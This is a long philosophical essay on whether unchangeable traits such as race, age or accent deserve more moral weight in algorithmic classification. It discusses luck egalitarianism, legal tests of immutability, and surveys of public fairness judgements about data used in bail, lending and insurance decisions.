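# Immutability and discrimination: whether unchangeable traits deserve more weight in algorithmic classification

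## What makes a trait visible, unchangeable or changeable?

Immutability is the idea, in the law and philosophy of discrimination, that people have a stronger complaint when a decision goes against them because of a trait they cannot change than because of one they can. A trait here is any characteristic on which a decision about a person may rest, such as race, age, accent, criminal record or choice of web browser. American courts have used the idea since the 1970s to help decide which groups the law protects. Scholars have mostly attacked it, and the legal scholar Helfand (2009), in *The Usual Suspect Classifications*, found hardly anyone still defending it. The question has returned now that software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or parole, and may sort people by hundreds of characteristics that no legislature has listed.

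An employer might ask applicants to answer the same questions on video and use software to score and rank the recordings. An applicant whose answers are as good as anyone's could rank near the bottom because of her accent, the pronunciation she shares with a group of speakers. Schlosser (2026) reported a similar result in *Accent bias*. In a University of Washington study, models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers, although all the speakers read the same script.

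According to the legal advocacy group Public Justice, D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who speaks English with a deaf accent, applied for a manager's post at the software company Intuit. She had to use a video interview platform from the firm HireVue that transcribes answers by speech recognition. She did not get the promotion, and in March 2025 she alleged race and disability discrimination, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). Intuit denies the allegations. HireVue says Intuit used no AI-backed assessment in that hiring process, according to the American Society of Employers' *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*.

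An applicant marked down for her accent probably did not choose it, but she might be able to soften it with practice. Whether anyone may fairly expect her to is a separate question. The word "immutable" tends to blur the differences between whether she chose the trait, whether she can change it, and whether she should have to.

### Discrimination, direct and indirect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts by defining discrimination as disadvantage that falls on someone because of a trait they have. An employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women discriminates in this sense, even if she finds a better-paid job the next week, because she still lost this one. The definition leaves open whether a discriminatory act is wrong. Some writers include wrongness in the definition, but the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson warns that this brings in unexamined moral assumptions.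 The neutral definition suits a discussion of immutability, where the dispute is over whether a trait's changeability affects the wrongness of discrimination based on it.

Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person worse because of the trait itself, and indirect when a rule doesn't mention the trait but still disadvantages people who have it. The encyclopedia's example is an employer who hires only applicants with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black people than white people have finished high school.

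Philosophers disagree about what it means to lose out "because" of a trait. Some require the trait to be among the decision-maker's motives, while others require only that it caused the outcome. Software has no motives in the ordinary sense, so the causal account is easier to apply to it. The usual test is whether the same person would have fared better without the trait. The University of Washington comparison approximates this by keeping the words the same and changing the speaker, though two speakers can differ in pace or pitch as well as accent. The test also gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough. An applicant whose accent lowers her score below the passing mark, and who also lacks a licence the job requires, would have been rejected with any accent.

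### How a classifier reaches a decision

Much of this software consists of classifiers, programs that use information about a person, called features, to assign the person to a category. A classifier may predict a future event, such as whether a borrower will repay, or identify a present fact, such as whether the person holding a phone is its owner (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*).

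In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen describes how such a program usually works. It receives data about a person, calculates the probability that they have some target property, and makes or recommends a decision based on whether that probability is above or below a threshold. An interview system, for example, might use speaking rate, pauses and the words of an automatic transcript to estimate the probability that an applicant will do well in the job, and advance those who score at least 0.70. If the speech recognition garbles a good applicant's accented answer, their score could drop from 0.74 to 0.66, and the system would reject them.

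Thomsen applies the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination to such systems in a purely formal way. A program that raises the predicted price of a house when the seller is male treats men and women differently directly, because sex is one of its inputs. A program that predicts basketball skill from height does so indirectly. It has no information about sex, but height correlates with sex, so men get higher scores on average. Such a correlation may be accurate, or it may come from biased data, as when police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and so record more crime there.

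A proxy is a feature that stands in for another trait because the two correlate. In lending, for instance, postcode can be a proxy for race. Deleting race from the inputs achieves little if the remaining features, alone or in combination, carry most of the same information, and with thousands of inputs, the developers may not know this. Recordings contain accent even if nobody lists it as a feature, and accent can itself be a proxy for national origin or ethnicity.

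### Three meanings of "immutable"

Helfand found courts and scholars unsure whether an immutable trait is one that a person did not choose, one that a person cannot change, or one that nobody should force a person to change. For race, the three definitions mostly agree, which may be why writers often treat them as one. Even the Stanford entry on discrimination combines the first two when it describes the view that only immutable traits can be a basis for discrimination. It defines such a trait as one that a person is not responsible for having acquired or cannot choose to be without.

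Other traits are immutable in one sense but not in another. A person may have chosen the act that led to a criminal record but be unable to undo the record, as the legal scholar Jessica Clarke points out in *Against Immutability* (2015). Nobody chooses their country of birth, but some people later become citizens of another. A religious believer may have converted as an adult and be able to convert again, but most people would still be appalled if an employer asked a believer to do so.

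In the plain sense, an immutable trait is one that a person cannot change, however they acquired it. Legal tests are broader. Strict immutability, also called "old" immutability, covers traits that people did not choose or cannot change. Extended immutability, also called "new" or "soft" immutability, adds traits that people should not have to change. This addition requires a moral judgment. Even if phoneticians find that a speaker can lose her accent, a judge can still call it immutable under the extended test, but only after deciding that it would be wrong to demand the change. Clarke objects that the label hides this judgment from scrutiny.

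### Responsibility for acquiring a trait and for keeping it

The everyday version of the idea is that it is worse to lose out because of a trait one "cannot help having". The philosopher Bert Heinrichs noticed that this phrase refers to both the past and the future. Thomsen (2011), in *But some groups are more equal than others*, worked out the two resulting meanings: that people are not responsible for having acquired the trait, or that they are not responsible for continuing to have it.

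Thomsen develops an example from Heinrichs. A reckless driver crashes and suffers an incurable disability. The driver is responsible for acquiring the disability but cannot remove it. Another person becomes disabled in an accident for which she bears no responsibility, and doctors give her a standing offer of a therapy that would remove the disability. If she declines, she is at least partly responsible for keeping it. The driver has the better claim to protection if unchangeability is what counts, but the second person has the better claim if what counts is being blameless for acquiring the disability.

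People can also be responsible for neither acquiring a trait nor keeping it, as with race, or for both. Thomsen's example of someone responsible for both is a convert who changed religion deliberately and says, plausibly, that she could change again. A ban on religious discrimination still protects her.

How a person acquired a trait depends on that person's history. Thomsen argues that it is hard to think of a trait that nobody could acquire involuntarily, so a list of traits people are not responsible for acquiring would either include almost every trait or have to differ for each person. Whether people can get rid of a trait depends more on the trait itself. He concludes that only this question could, even in principle, produce one stable list of the kind a statute contains. He doubts that this approach succeeds, because he sees no good reason to consider whether people can lose a trait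 while ignoring how they acquired it. Luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own, tends, if anything, to emphasize how they acquired it.

### Degrees of change, and visibility

Few traits are clearly changeable or clearly unchangeable, and judges have recognized this. In rulings that Helfand collects, a federal court in Kansas in 1991 treated a trait as immutable if a person could change it only at "a prohibitive cost", and the Connecticut Supreme Court in 2008 considered the "relative ease or difficulty" of changing a trait.

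Changing a trait may take money, as with a move to a more expensive district, or years of work, as with a degree. Some attempts fail, as when a person diets for a decade without lasting weight loss. Change can also bring losses that are harder to measure. The Connecticut court wrote of traits that people can alter only with "significant damage to the individual's sense of self", and leaving a religion can mean leaving a family too.

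A trait is changeable if the person who has it could alter it, however difficult that would be. This broad definition includes many traits that are also unavoidable, meaning that a person could avoid them only by making sacrifices that no one could reasonably ask of them. Whether a trait is unavoidable depends largely on the person. Someone who cannot afford the fees, for example, cannot get a professional qualification. The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Thomsen quotes, called accents "(relatively) uncontrollable", and the qualifier seems right, since practice can partly change an accent. Dialect, a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary, raises the same problem, but changing it requires more relearning.

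Visibility is separate from changeability. A trait is visible if others can perceive it directly, by sight or hearing, without records or inference. The legal scholar Kenji Yoshino (1998) observed in *Assimilationist Bias in Equal Protection* that courts have stressed that race and sex appear to be both immutable and visible, but traits often have only one of these properties. For example, a blood group is unchangeable but not visible, while a hairstyle is visible but can be changed in an hour. Visibility also varies with the setting, so an accent that is absent from a written application is obvious within seconds in a recorded one.

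### Eight traits compared

For a typical adult, eight traits compare roughly as follows.

| Trait | Did the person choose it? | Can the person change it? | What change costs | Is it visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | No (disputed) | No price buys it, on the usual view | Usually, by sight |
| Age | No | No, though it changes by itself | No price buys it | Roughly, by sight |
| Religion | Sometimes; many people inherit it | Yes (disputed) | Possible loss of identity, family and community | Only through dress or practice |
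| Weight | Disputed | In part (disputed) | Time and effort, with doubtful success | Yes, by sight |
| Criminal record | Usually the act behind it (disputed) | Rarely, where the law allows sealing or erasure | Legal fees and waiting time | No; it takes a records check |
| Accent | Usually not | In part (disputed) | Practice, money, possible loss of identity | Yes, by ear |
| Home address | Yes, within what the person can afford (disputed) | Yes | Rent, removal costs, distance from work and family | No; it takes a form or a record |
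| Web browser | Usually | Yes | A few minutes | No, though websites can usually detect it |

The entry for race is less certain than it looks. The social psychologist Kay Deaux, in *Ethnic/racial Identity*, reviews research showing that people's ethnic identities can change across situations and over time. That research concerns how people define themselves, so it is less relevant when an interviewer classifies an applicant by appearance without asking how they identify.

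Whether people can change their weight or religion is disputed, for nearly opposite reasons. Many people attribute weight to diet and lifestyle, and so blame heavy people for it. Clarke asks why obesity should be more blameworthy than heart disease, which the law protects even though it also has behavioural causes. She adds that most people would change their weight if they could, so the obstacle is mainly how hard it is. A believer can formally leave a church in an afternoon but may still hold the belief. In a passage Clarke quotes, one federal appeals court described religion as often "a deep psychological commitment" and grouped it with skin color as a characteristic that is immutable or at least tenacious.

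A criminal record may not result from a person's choices. People can have arrest records without being convicted, and some convictions are mistaken, so a person with a record may have done nothing wrong. How much speakers can change their accent is partly an empirical question, and the answer varies with their age and the accent they are aiming for.

The law follows any such ranking only loosely. People can change their home address by moving, yet the District of Columbia makes place of residence a protected ground, a trait that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Rents and family ties also limit where many residents can live. Where postcode is a proxy for race, a lender who turns down everyone from one district mostly turns down people of one race, who could change their address but not their race.

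## Why might a trait that cannot be avoided carry more moral weight?

Many people feel that a borrower denied a loan because of her race has a stronger complaint than one denied the same loan because of her postcode. Thomsen is a critic of this idea, but he complains in *But some groups are more equal than others* that the literature dismisses it too quickly, and he had to reconstruct the case for it before arguing against it.

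He starts from two applicants who fail to get a job. One lacks the technical qualifications. Her own choices explain part of that, and she can take classes and apply again. The other is Black, or a woman, and the employer holds that against her. Nothing she did brought this about, and nothing she can do will alter it. The thought behind the contrast has roughly this form:

1. Other things being equal, it is unfair for a decision to leave a person worse off on a ground that she had no reasonable opportunity to avoid.
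2. A person with an unavoidable trait has no reasonable opportunity to avoid a decision that rests on that trait.
3. A person with an easily changed trait does have such an opportunity.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, a decision that disadvantages someone for an unavoidable trait is unfair in a way that the same decision about an easily changed trait is not, and the person has a weightier complaint.

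Premise 2 follows almost directly from what "unavoidable" means, so most of the dispute is about premise 1.

A baseball coach who prefers a left-handed pitcher because of the opposing team does nothing obviously wrong, although players hardly control which hand they throw with. A defender of the argument can appeal to the phrase "other things being equal" and reply that the preference is unfair to right-handers in one respect, but that the benefit to the team outweighs the unfairness. Thomsen is undecided about whether this reply works. The conclusion is also only comparative, so decisions based on changeable traits, such as a refusal to hire converts, can still be wrong for some other reason.

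Some people accept the argument because they think being unable to change a trait is bad in itself, while others accept it because they see that inability only as a sign that the person is not to blame for having the trait.

### Luck egalitarianism

The best-known support for premise 1 comes from luck egalitarianism, though the intuition behind it is much older than the name. In a passage that Clarke quotes, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that if virtue is the greatest good, people ought to receive it according to what they have done to deserve it. Instead, he wrote, "the fatality of birth" condemns multitudes to moral depravity through the fault of their parents, of society or of circumstances, and "certainly through no fault of their own". Mill treats even a bad character as something a person can inherit, which goes well beyond race or sex.

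Much of the modern view's vocabulary comes from Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981), which distinguishes option luck, the outcome of a deliberate gamble, from brute luck, the outcome of risks a person did not choose to run. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, while a pedestrian hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. On this view, it is fair for people to bear the results of their option luck, but they have a claim to compensation for at least some of their bad brute luck.

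Dworkin still expected people to bear the cost of tastes they identify with, even tastes they never chose. G. A. Cohen objected in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that responsibility should depend on whether a disadvantage results from choice or luck, including luck in one's tastes. On Cohen's view, someone who cannot help having an expensive taste has a claim to compensation. The same disagreement applies to traits like accent. If a speaker chose neither her accent nor her attachment to it, Cohen's view gives her a claim on both counts, while Dworkin's gives her a weaker claim based on the attachment.

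Shlomi Segall's *What's So Bad about Discrimination?* (2012) applies egalitarian ideas to discrimination, arguing that it is bad when and because it undermines equality of opportunity. An employer who refuses to consider women gives men and women unequal chances at the job. A luck egalitarian will add that no woman's choices produced the inequality.

Responsibility is what matters here, and unchangeability is useful mainly as evidence about it. Thomsen notes that defenders often seem to use immutability to pick out traits that we can be fairly certain people are not responsible for having. This evidence can mislead, though. The reckless driver who caused his own incurable disability is responsible for a trait he cannot change, so a consistent luck egalitarian should give him less protection than someone who was born disabled.

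The support is also limited to people who care about luck in this way. Utilitarians judge outcomes by the total good, however it came about. Libertarians hold that people owe nothing for another person's position unless they unjustly caused it. Thomsen does not think this is a serious objection, because the intuition appeals to many people who have no settled moral theory. A defender can also point to considerations that do not depend on luck.

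### The value of having a choice

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon asked why people want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. One reason is practical, since a diner who orders for herself is more likely to get a meal she enjoys. A choice can also express the chooser's feelings, as when a person picks a present for a friend. And being allowed to choose can be a mark of standing, because a society that makes an adult's decisions for her treats her as incompetent.

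Scanlon argued that a person who had a fair chance to avoid a harm has less to complain about. In his example, officials have to move hazardous waste through a town. They fence off the site and warn the residents, but one man goes in out of curiosity and is harmed. Scanlon judges the case by what the officials did. If they gave people adequate warning and protection, they did what they owed to everyone, including him. A luck egalitarian would instead look at the man's choice and say that he brought the harm on himself.

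The same reasoning applies to a hiring rule. If an employer announces a typing test a month in advance, applicants have time to practise, but no amount of warning would help older applicants if the employer rejects everyone over 50. An older applicant lacks an opportunity that she has reason to want, and this matters regardless of whether she is to blame for anything.

This account is also more favorable to the reckless driver. He once had an opportunity to avoid his disability, but we can still ask whether it was enough to justify closing a whole range of jobs to him for life because of a few seconds of bad driving. However, Scanlon's reasoning gives no special place to strictly unchangeable traits. A choice is worth little to someone who would be ruined by making it, so a trait's moral weight depends on how hard the trait is to avoid.

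### Penalties that cannot change behaviour

Penalties also cannot deter people from having a trait they cannot change. In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered a workers' compensation scheme that denied death benefits to a man's children because their parents were not married. The Court held that penalizing the child was an unjust and "ineffectual" way to deter the parent.

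Clarke doubts the Court's claim that the rule was "ineffectual" as a deterrent. The Court cited no evidence for it, and she thinks a threat to their children would deter many potential parents as much as a threat to themselves. She suspects that the justices did not look into the question because they would have found the rule unjust either way. That seems right, and it means the case supports the deterrence argument less than it first appears to.

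A penalty meant to change behaviour cannot work if people are unable to change the trait it penalises. A surcharge may lead some smokers to quit, but 60-year-olds cannot respond to one by changing their age. Utilitarians can accept this reasoning as readily as anyone else.

But this point removes only one possible justification for a disadvantage, which is deterrence. An insurer that charges older customers more is usually trying to cover expected claims, and it can give that as its reason. The point also doesn't protect every trait that people cannot get rid of. A convicted person cannot undo a criminal record, but the prospect of losing job offers might have discouraged the crime. The point is strongest for traits that people can neither avoid acquiring nor lose afterwards.

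It also supports discrimination against people with changeable traits less than one might expect. Whether such treatment motivates people to change is an empirical question, and Clarke observes that people rarely examine it as one. People who feel shamed may hide the trait or avoid seeking help instead of changing.

### No exit from repeated disadvantage

An applicant rejected because of one manager's odd prejudice can apply to another firm, but if most firms share the prejudice, she will keep meeting it. Thomsen draws here on the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who imagined an employer that wants only red-haired staff. One such employer would hardly affect how blondes and brunettes see their prospects. But if many employers did the same, people with other hair colours might lose the motivation to develop their talents, especially if hair colour were central to how they saw themselves.

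Being able to change is valuable in this situation because it would end the whole series of losses. A person who cannot change has to absorb each one, and the losses probably make each other worse, because a tenth rejection falls on someone who is already short of money and confidence. Immutability therefore matters in itself here, whoever is to blame for the trait, but only in combination with a pattern of treatment. For example, nobody can change whether the digits of their birth year add up to an odd number, but hardly anyone makes decisions on that basis, so people with odd sums face no series of losses to escape.

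The pattern raises a difficulty about responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its discussion of cumulative harm. If each employer contributes only a tiny part of the total harm, it is hard to explain what any one of them did wrong, because the total would be nearly the same without that employer. Thomsen answers a related argument with Derek Parfit's view that it is a mistake to treat a very small harm as no harm. This answer seems sound in showing that the employer does some wrong, but it would make that wrong very small, which is not how most people think of a refusal to hire someone because of her race.

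### Measuring the burden

The value of a way out depends on its price, and a simple sum makes this easier to see. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that a classification causes a person a loss *L* if she keeps the trait, and that escaping it would cost her *C*, where *C* includes everything she gives up by changing. If she picks the cheaper option, her burden is the smaller of the two:

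burden = min(*L*, *C*)

With a loss of 10, the cases compare as follows.

| Trait | Cost of changing | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Unchangeable | No price is enough | 10 |
| Changeable for 2 in money | 2 | 2 |
| Changeable for 2 in money and 9 in lost identity | 11 | 10 |

The unchangeable trait is five times as burdensome as the one that costs 2 to change, so the everyday intuition is partly right. But the trait that costs 11 to change is exactly as burdensome as the unchangeable one, because a sensible person would keep it and accept the loss. Whenever changing a trait would cost more than the loss, the burden is the same as if change were impossible. On this account, strict immutability is too narrow a test, and a court or company that asks only whether a person *could* change will miss some of the heaviest burdens.

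Many attempts to change a trait fail, and the calculation can include that risk. If trying to change carries a burden of 2 and works half the time, a person who tries bears that burden and still has an even chance of losing 10, for an average burden of 7. That is closer to the unchangeable case than to the easy one.

Repetition changes the result more sharply. Suppose five employers in turn use the same classification, each causing a loss of 10, and one change would satisfy all of them. The person with the unchangeable trait bears a burden of 50, while the person who could change for 11 does so and bears only 11. She would have kept her identity and lost the job if there were a single employer, but with five she gives up her identity. An observer who sees only the result might conclude that her trait was easy to change.

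The sum leaves out the insult of being asked to change, which a person may feel even when changing would cost her nothing. It also leaves out whether the requirement has any purpose. A pointless rule that costs people 2 may be harder to justify than a fire service's fitness standard that costs some of them 10. The sum assumes that the person knows about the classification and can afford the change, but a fee of 2 may be trivial for one applicant and out of reach for another. And it puts money and identity on a single scale, although few people could say how many pounds their accent or their faith is worth. The sum is best seen as measuring one part of the complaint, how much a classification costs the person.

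### Is the luck premise sound?

Luck egalitarianism has attracted more criticism than any of the other arguments for giving unavoidable traits more moral weight. Elizabeth Anderson named the view in an article attacking it, *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), and Clarke applies her objections and several others to the use of immutability in law.

One objection is that chance and choice are hard to separate. Talent seems to be a matter of luck, and so, at least in part, does the willingness to work hard. Parents with money pass on advantages that later look like merit. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler points out that "unchosen features" of people's personalities and surroundings routinely influence their voluntary choices. An applicant without a degree may have decided against university at 17, in a family where nobody had gone and nobody could pay. If luck affects choices this much,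 nearly every trait is unchosen, and the distinction between traits that deserve protection and traits that do not starts to disappear. Mill's remark about inherited depravity suggests the same problem.

Luck egalitarians have answers to this. Cohen accepted that his view makes political philosophy depend on the problem of free will, but saw this as no reason to reject it. A less ambitious reply is that responsibility comes in degrees. People had some control over their qualifications and none over their year of birth, and the argument depends only on that comparison. John Roemer's formal model, for instance, compares a person's effort only with that of others in similar circumstances. These replies seem adequate for the clear cases but help less with weight, accent or debt, where people most want to know how much control a person had.

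Anderson's main objection to luck egalitarianism is that it is harsh on people who chose badly. She gives the example of an uninsured driver who causes a crash and lies injured at the roadside. On a pure version of the view, she argues, nobody owes him emergency treatment or, if he survives with a disability, accommodation for it. Defenders may reply that some outcomes are too terrible for anyone to deserve, however careless they were. Anderson answers that luck egalitarianism doesn't support this concession, so it has to come from some other moral theory.

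She may be right about that, but it is not clearly a defect. A person can believe that luck matters to fairness and that mercy or need matters too. The argument from unavoidability is only that unavoidable traits carry *more* weight, so someone can accept it without abandoning the driver. The harshness is a greater problem when someone uses the argument in reverse and treats a person's responsibility for a trait as permission to disadvantage her for it. Clarke finds this reasoning behind the refusal to protect heavy people and people with criminal records. The numbered argument does not support it, because even if being blameless strengthens a complaint, someone who is partly to blame can still have a complaint.

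Applying the view can also be intrusive. If people are protected only when they aren't responsible for a trait, somebody has to investigate how each person came to have it. Clarke compares this to claiming disability benefits in the United States, where a claimant has to convince officials that she cannot work by playing down her abilities and her hopes of returning to a job. An applicant who had to prove that she could not help her accent would be in a similar position. A statute that protects a trait for everyone, without an inquiry into each person's history, avoids most of this. It also protects some people who did choose the trait, but a luck egalitarian could accept that as reasonable because it spares everyone the inquiry.

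The objection that seems most serious in practice comes from psychology. Observers who have already judged a person to be at fault tend to exaggerate how much the person chose and caused what happened. The psychologist Mark Alicke calls this "blame validation". Observers can also blame people who plainly did nothing wrong. In a 1966 experiment by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, which Clarke cites through Alicke's review, participants watched a student receive what they believed were electric shocks, and some came to blame the student.

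Choice is a problematic test because people who already dislike heavy people or immigrants will be more inclined to think that heavy people could have avoided being heavy, or that immigrants could speak differently if they tried. Observers may therefore judge the groups that most need protection to be the least entitled to it.

Because people regularly misapply the luck egalitarian principle against the same groups, it is a poor basis for a legal rule, even though their errors don't refute the principle itself. A luck egalitarian could better reply that judges and juries should rely less on impressions. Researchers can follow adults who try to lose an accent or keep weight off and see whether they succeed, but it is much harder to check whether a particular person chose her accent. This is a practical reason to ask whether people can lose a trait rather than how they came to have it.

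### Do people share the intuition?

Philosophers who appeal to a widespread feeling about luck seldom check how widespread it is. Several surveys on the fairness of data use in general give some indication, but none varied a person's control over a trait while keeping everything else fixed.

The most direct evidence comes from *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 576 people in the United States in autumn 2017. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, and a survey firm recruited the other 380 to match the census. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. The program was COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of further crime from a long questionnaire. Respondents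 rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information in the questionnaire.

Respondents also rated each kind of information on eight properties, including its relevance, its reliability and how private it is. One property was "volitionality", which the researchers took from luck egalitarianism and explained as the extent to which a feature results from a person's own will. Respondents rated it through the statement "A person can change <feature> by making a choice or decision." The theory concerns how people acquired a trait, but the statement concerns whether they can change it now. A defendant may have past convictions that resulted from their own choices but that they cannot change now.

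Volitionality predicted judgements of fairness, but only weakly. Each extra point on its scale multiplied the odds that a respondent would call the use of a feature fair by 1.18, while each extra point of relevance multiplied them by 2.47. If a respondent was equally likely to say "fair" or "unfair", one more point of volitionality would raise the chance of "fair" from 50% to about 54%, and one more point of relevance would raise it from 50% to about 71%. Moving all the way from 1 to 7 on volitionality would multiply the odds by about 2.7, only slightly more than a single point of relevance.

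The ratings of particular features are consistent with this. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% thought it fair to use the criminal records of family and friends, which a defendant controls much less. But even fewer, 21%, approved of using education and behaviour at school, which most people would say a person at least partly controls. Someone who cared mainly about control would probably have rated education and school behaviour as fairer to use than the records of family and friends.

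Respondents also disagreed about which features people can change. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (consensus), agreement about volitionality was below 0.5 for all ten features. But a single statistical model could predict between 87% and 88% of the fairness judgements from the property ratings. People seem to disagree mainly about what a feature is like, and to reason in similar ways once they have decided.

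Grgić-Hlača and colleagues find this encouraging, since better data might settle the factual disputes. But if people decide how much control defendants have partly by how much they blame them, as in blame validation, better data may not change their minds. The researchers also ran a separate survey that asked about the properties without mentioning fairness. The answers were very similar, so the fairness questions themselves did not distort the ratings much. Respondents could still have arrived with a low opinion of defendants, which then shaped both sets of answers. The study is also limited because none of its ten features was race, sex or age, the traits for which the intuition about unchangeability is supposed to be strongest.

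*Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) did include race and sex. Kiviat surveyed 1,095 American adults in February 2019, with results weighted to be nationally representative. Each respondent rated 16 types of data for a car insurer that wanted to predict claims and 16 for a lender that wanted to predict late repayment. Kiviat told them that the company's statistical analysis had found every type to be predictive, which should have made them more willing to accept its use. The table gives Kiviat's average ratings for the ten types that appeared in both scenarios, from 1 for "very unfair" to 5 for "very fair".

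| Type of data | Car insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Credit report or score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Zip code | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| Number of addresses in the past five years | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Sex or gender | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Social media activity | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Websites visited | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

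Respondents strongly objected to the use of race and sex, which fits the argument from unavoidability. But they objected about as strongly to groceries and browsing history, which people can change in a day. The ratings for speeding tickets are also hard to explain by control. Drivers have the same control over their speed whoever looks at the record, yet 75% of respondents thought it fair for an insurer to use tickets and only 33% thought it fair for a lender. The two uses differ in how obviously the tickets relate to what the company wants to predict.

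Control plays a clearer role in the written explanations. When respondents called a type of data unfair, their most common complaint was that it lumped together people who differed morally. A driver on the road at 3 a.m. might be coming home from a bar or going to a night shift. Someone with a low credit score might have been careless or had a large medical bill. Others mentioned rising rents that force people to move, and former spouses who delay childcare payments.

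These respondents did care whether people could help their situation, but they looked at the person's history rather than the type of data. That resembles luck egalitarianism more than a legal list of immutable traits. It also supports Thomsen's point that responsibility for acquiring a trait varies from person to person. A company that followed these respondents' reasoning would have to find out why each customer moved house, which would raise the problem of intrusion again.

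A more recent survey gives clearer evidence that unchangeable traits do not necessarily make a decision seem unfair. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, recruited 234 Americans with university degrees. In the main experiment, participants saw pairs of real defendants with similar criminal records. A program had labelled one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants said whether the difference was fair. Some participants also saw the defendants' race, sex or age, but none of these additions made a statistically significant difference. The share of "fair" answers was 54% without them and between 54% and 58% with them.

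At the end, Nguyen and colleagues asked which information a tool for predicting reoffending should use at all. Of the participants, 91.5% supported using criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6% race. Defendants cannot choose their age any more than their race, but almost six times as many participants accepted age. Their written comments suggest why, since many thought that a younger person might be less mature and have more years in which to offend, or that an older one had had time to reform. Those who mentioned race mostly said that it should play no part. The study did not directly test the effect of control over a trait, and people with degrees may not be typical, but unchangeability alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

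Opposition to unchangeable inputs can also weaken when people learn what the inputs are for. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making (2021)*, a review of the empirical literature, describes research from 2020 on tools that assess defendants before trial. Respondents generally disliked including race and gender, but support rose substantially once they heard that doing so could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. Defendants' race was equally unchangeable before and after the explanation, so the shift did not come from a new belief about what people can control.

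## Can discrimination be wrong whether or not the trait can be changed?

Surveys cannot show whether people are right to accept the use of some unchangeable traits and reject the use of others, so philosophers use particular cases to test the idea that changeability matters.

The claim that immutability adds weight to a complaint of discrimination is harder to dismiss than two bolder claims. The boldest is that immutability is sufficient for wrongful discrimination, so that a decision is wrong whenever it disadvantages someone for a trait she cannot change. The other is that immutability is necessary, so that only such decisions can be wrongful discrimination. Both are fairly easy to refute.

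### Unchangeable traits that can be fair grounds

It can be acceptable to treat people differently because of a trait they cannot change, or can change only in part. A music college does no wrong when it turns away violinists with little talent, although practice can improve their playing only so far. Foran (2022), in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination*, gives the similar examples of a fire service that needs strong recruits and an airline that will not hire blind pilots. A 12-year-old cannot change her age, but few people object to a law that keeps her from working in a factory. Gosseries (2014) observes in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?* that many people find it less troubling to keep under-18s from voting than to keep women from voting.

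The decision-maker has a good reason in each of these cases, and Foran builds a test on this. To decide whether the law should protect a trait, he suggests imagining someone with a good reason to use it and asking whether doing so would generally still be wrong. A shopkeeper with racist customers might lose money by hiring Black staff, which gives him a financial reason to refuse them, but refusing is still wrong. A fire service does nothing wrong when it rejects applicants who are too weak for the work. Nobody can change their race, and some people could never become strong enough, so something other than immutability must explain the difference between the two cases.

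Height is a more awkward example because it has nothing to do with most jobs. An accountancy firm that hires only tall people treats short applicants arbitrarily and arguably wrongs them. But the law does not usually protect height itself. A height rule becomes unlawful because of its connection with sex, as when an employer fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches and so dismisses far more women than men. Whether a decision is wrong is a separate question from whether the law should forbid it. Foran notes that a customer who avoids a shop because its owner is Black acts wrongly but breaks no law.

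### Changeable traits that are not fair grounds

Discriminating against a religious convert can be wrong even though she could convert again. This is the standard counterexample to the claim that discrimination is wrong only when the trait is immutable. Someone might reply that nobody really controls what they believe. Thomsen answers in *But some groups are more equal than others* that if even a deliberate convert is not responsible for her religion, people are responsible for very few of their traits. The reply would therefore save the claim only if almost every trait counted as immutable.

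The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives marital status as an example. People choose to marry and divorce, but a school that dismisses a teacher for getting married still seems to discriminate against her.

Pregnancy is a third case. Many women choose it, and it ends within months, but an employer who dismisses a woman for being pregnant plainly wrongs her. A defender of the necessity claim could reply that the employer is really discriminating by sex, which is much harder to change. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) discusses this reasoning in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*. People call such a dismissal gender discrimination, even if the employer would have treated a pregnant man no better, because almost everyone who becomes pregnant is a woman. The reply has some force for pregnancy, but it doesn't extend to marriage, which is open to both sexes, or to religion.

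The necessity claim also makes protection from discrimination depend on what medicine can change. Thomsen points out that surgery has made even sex, in principle, a matter of choice. Few people would say this made refusing to hire women more acceptable.

### Thomsen's argument against a fixed list

Many critics of immutability stop at counterexamples like these. Thomsen argues against the broader idea that only certain groups, fixed in advance, can suffer discrimination, which he calls the group-criterion. He quotes a definition from a European Union campaign that covers racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and by implication nothing else. He asks what could justify such a list.

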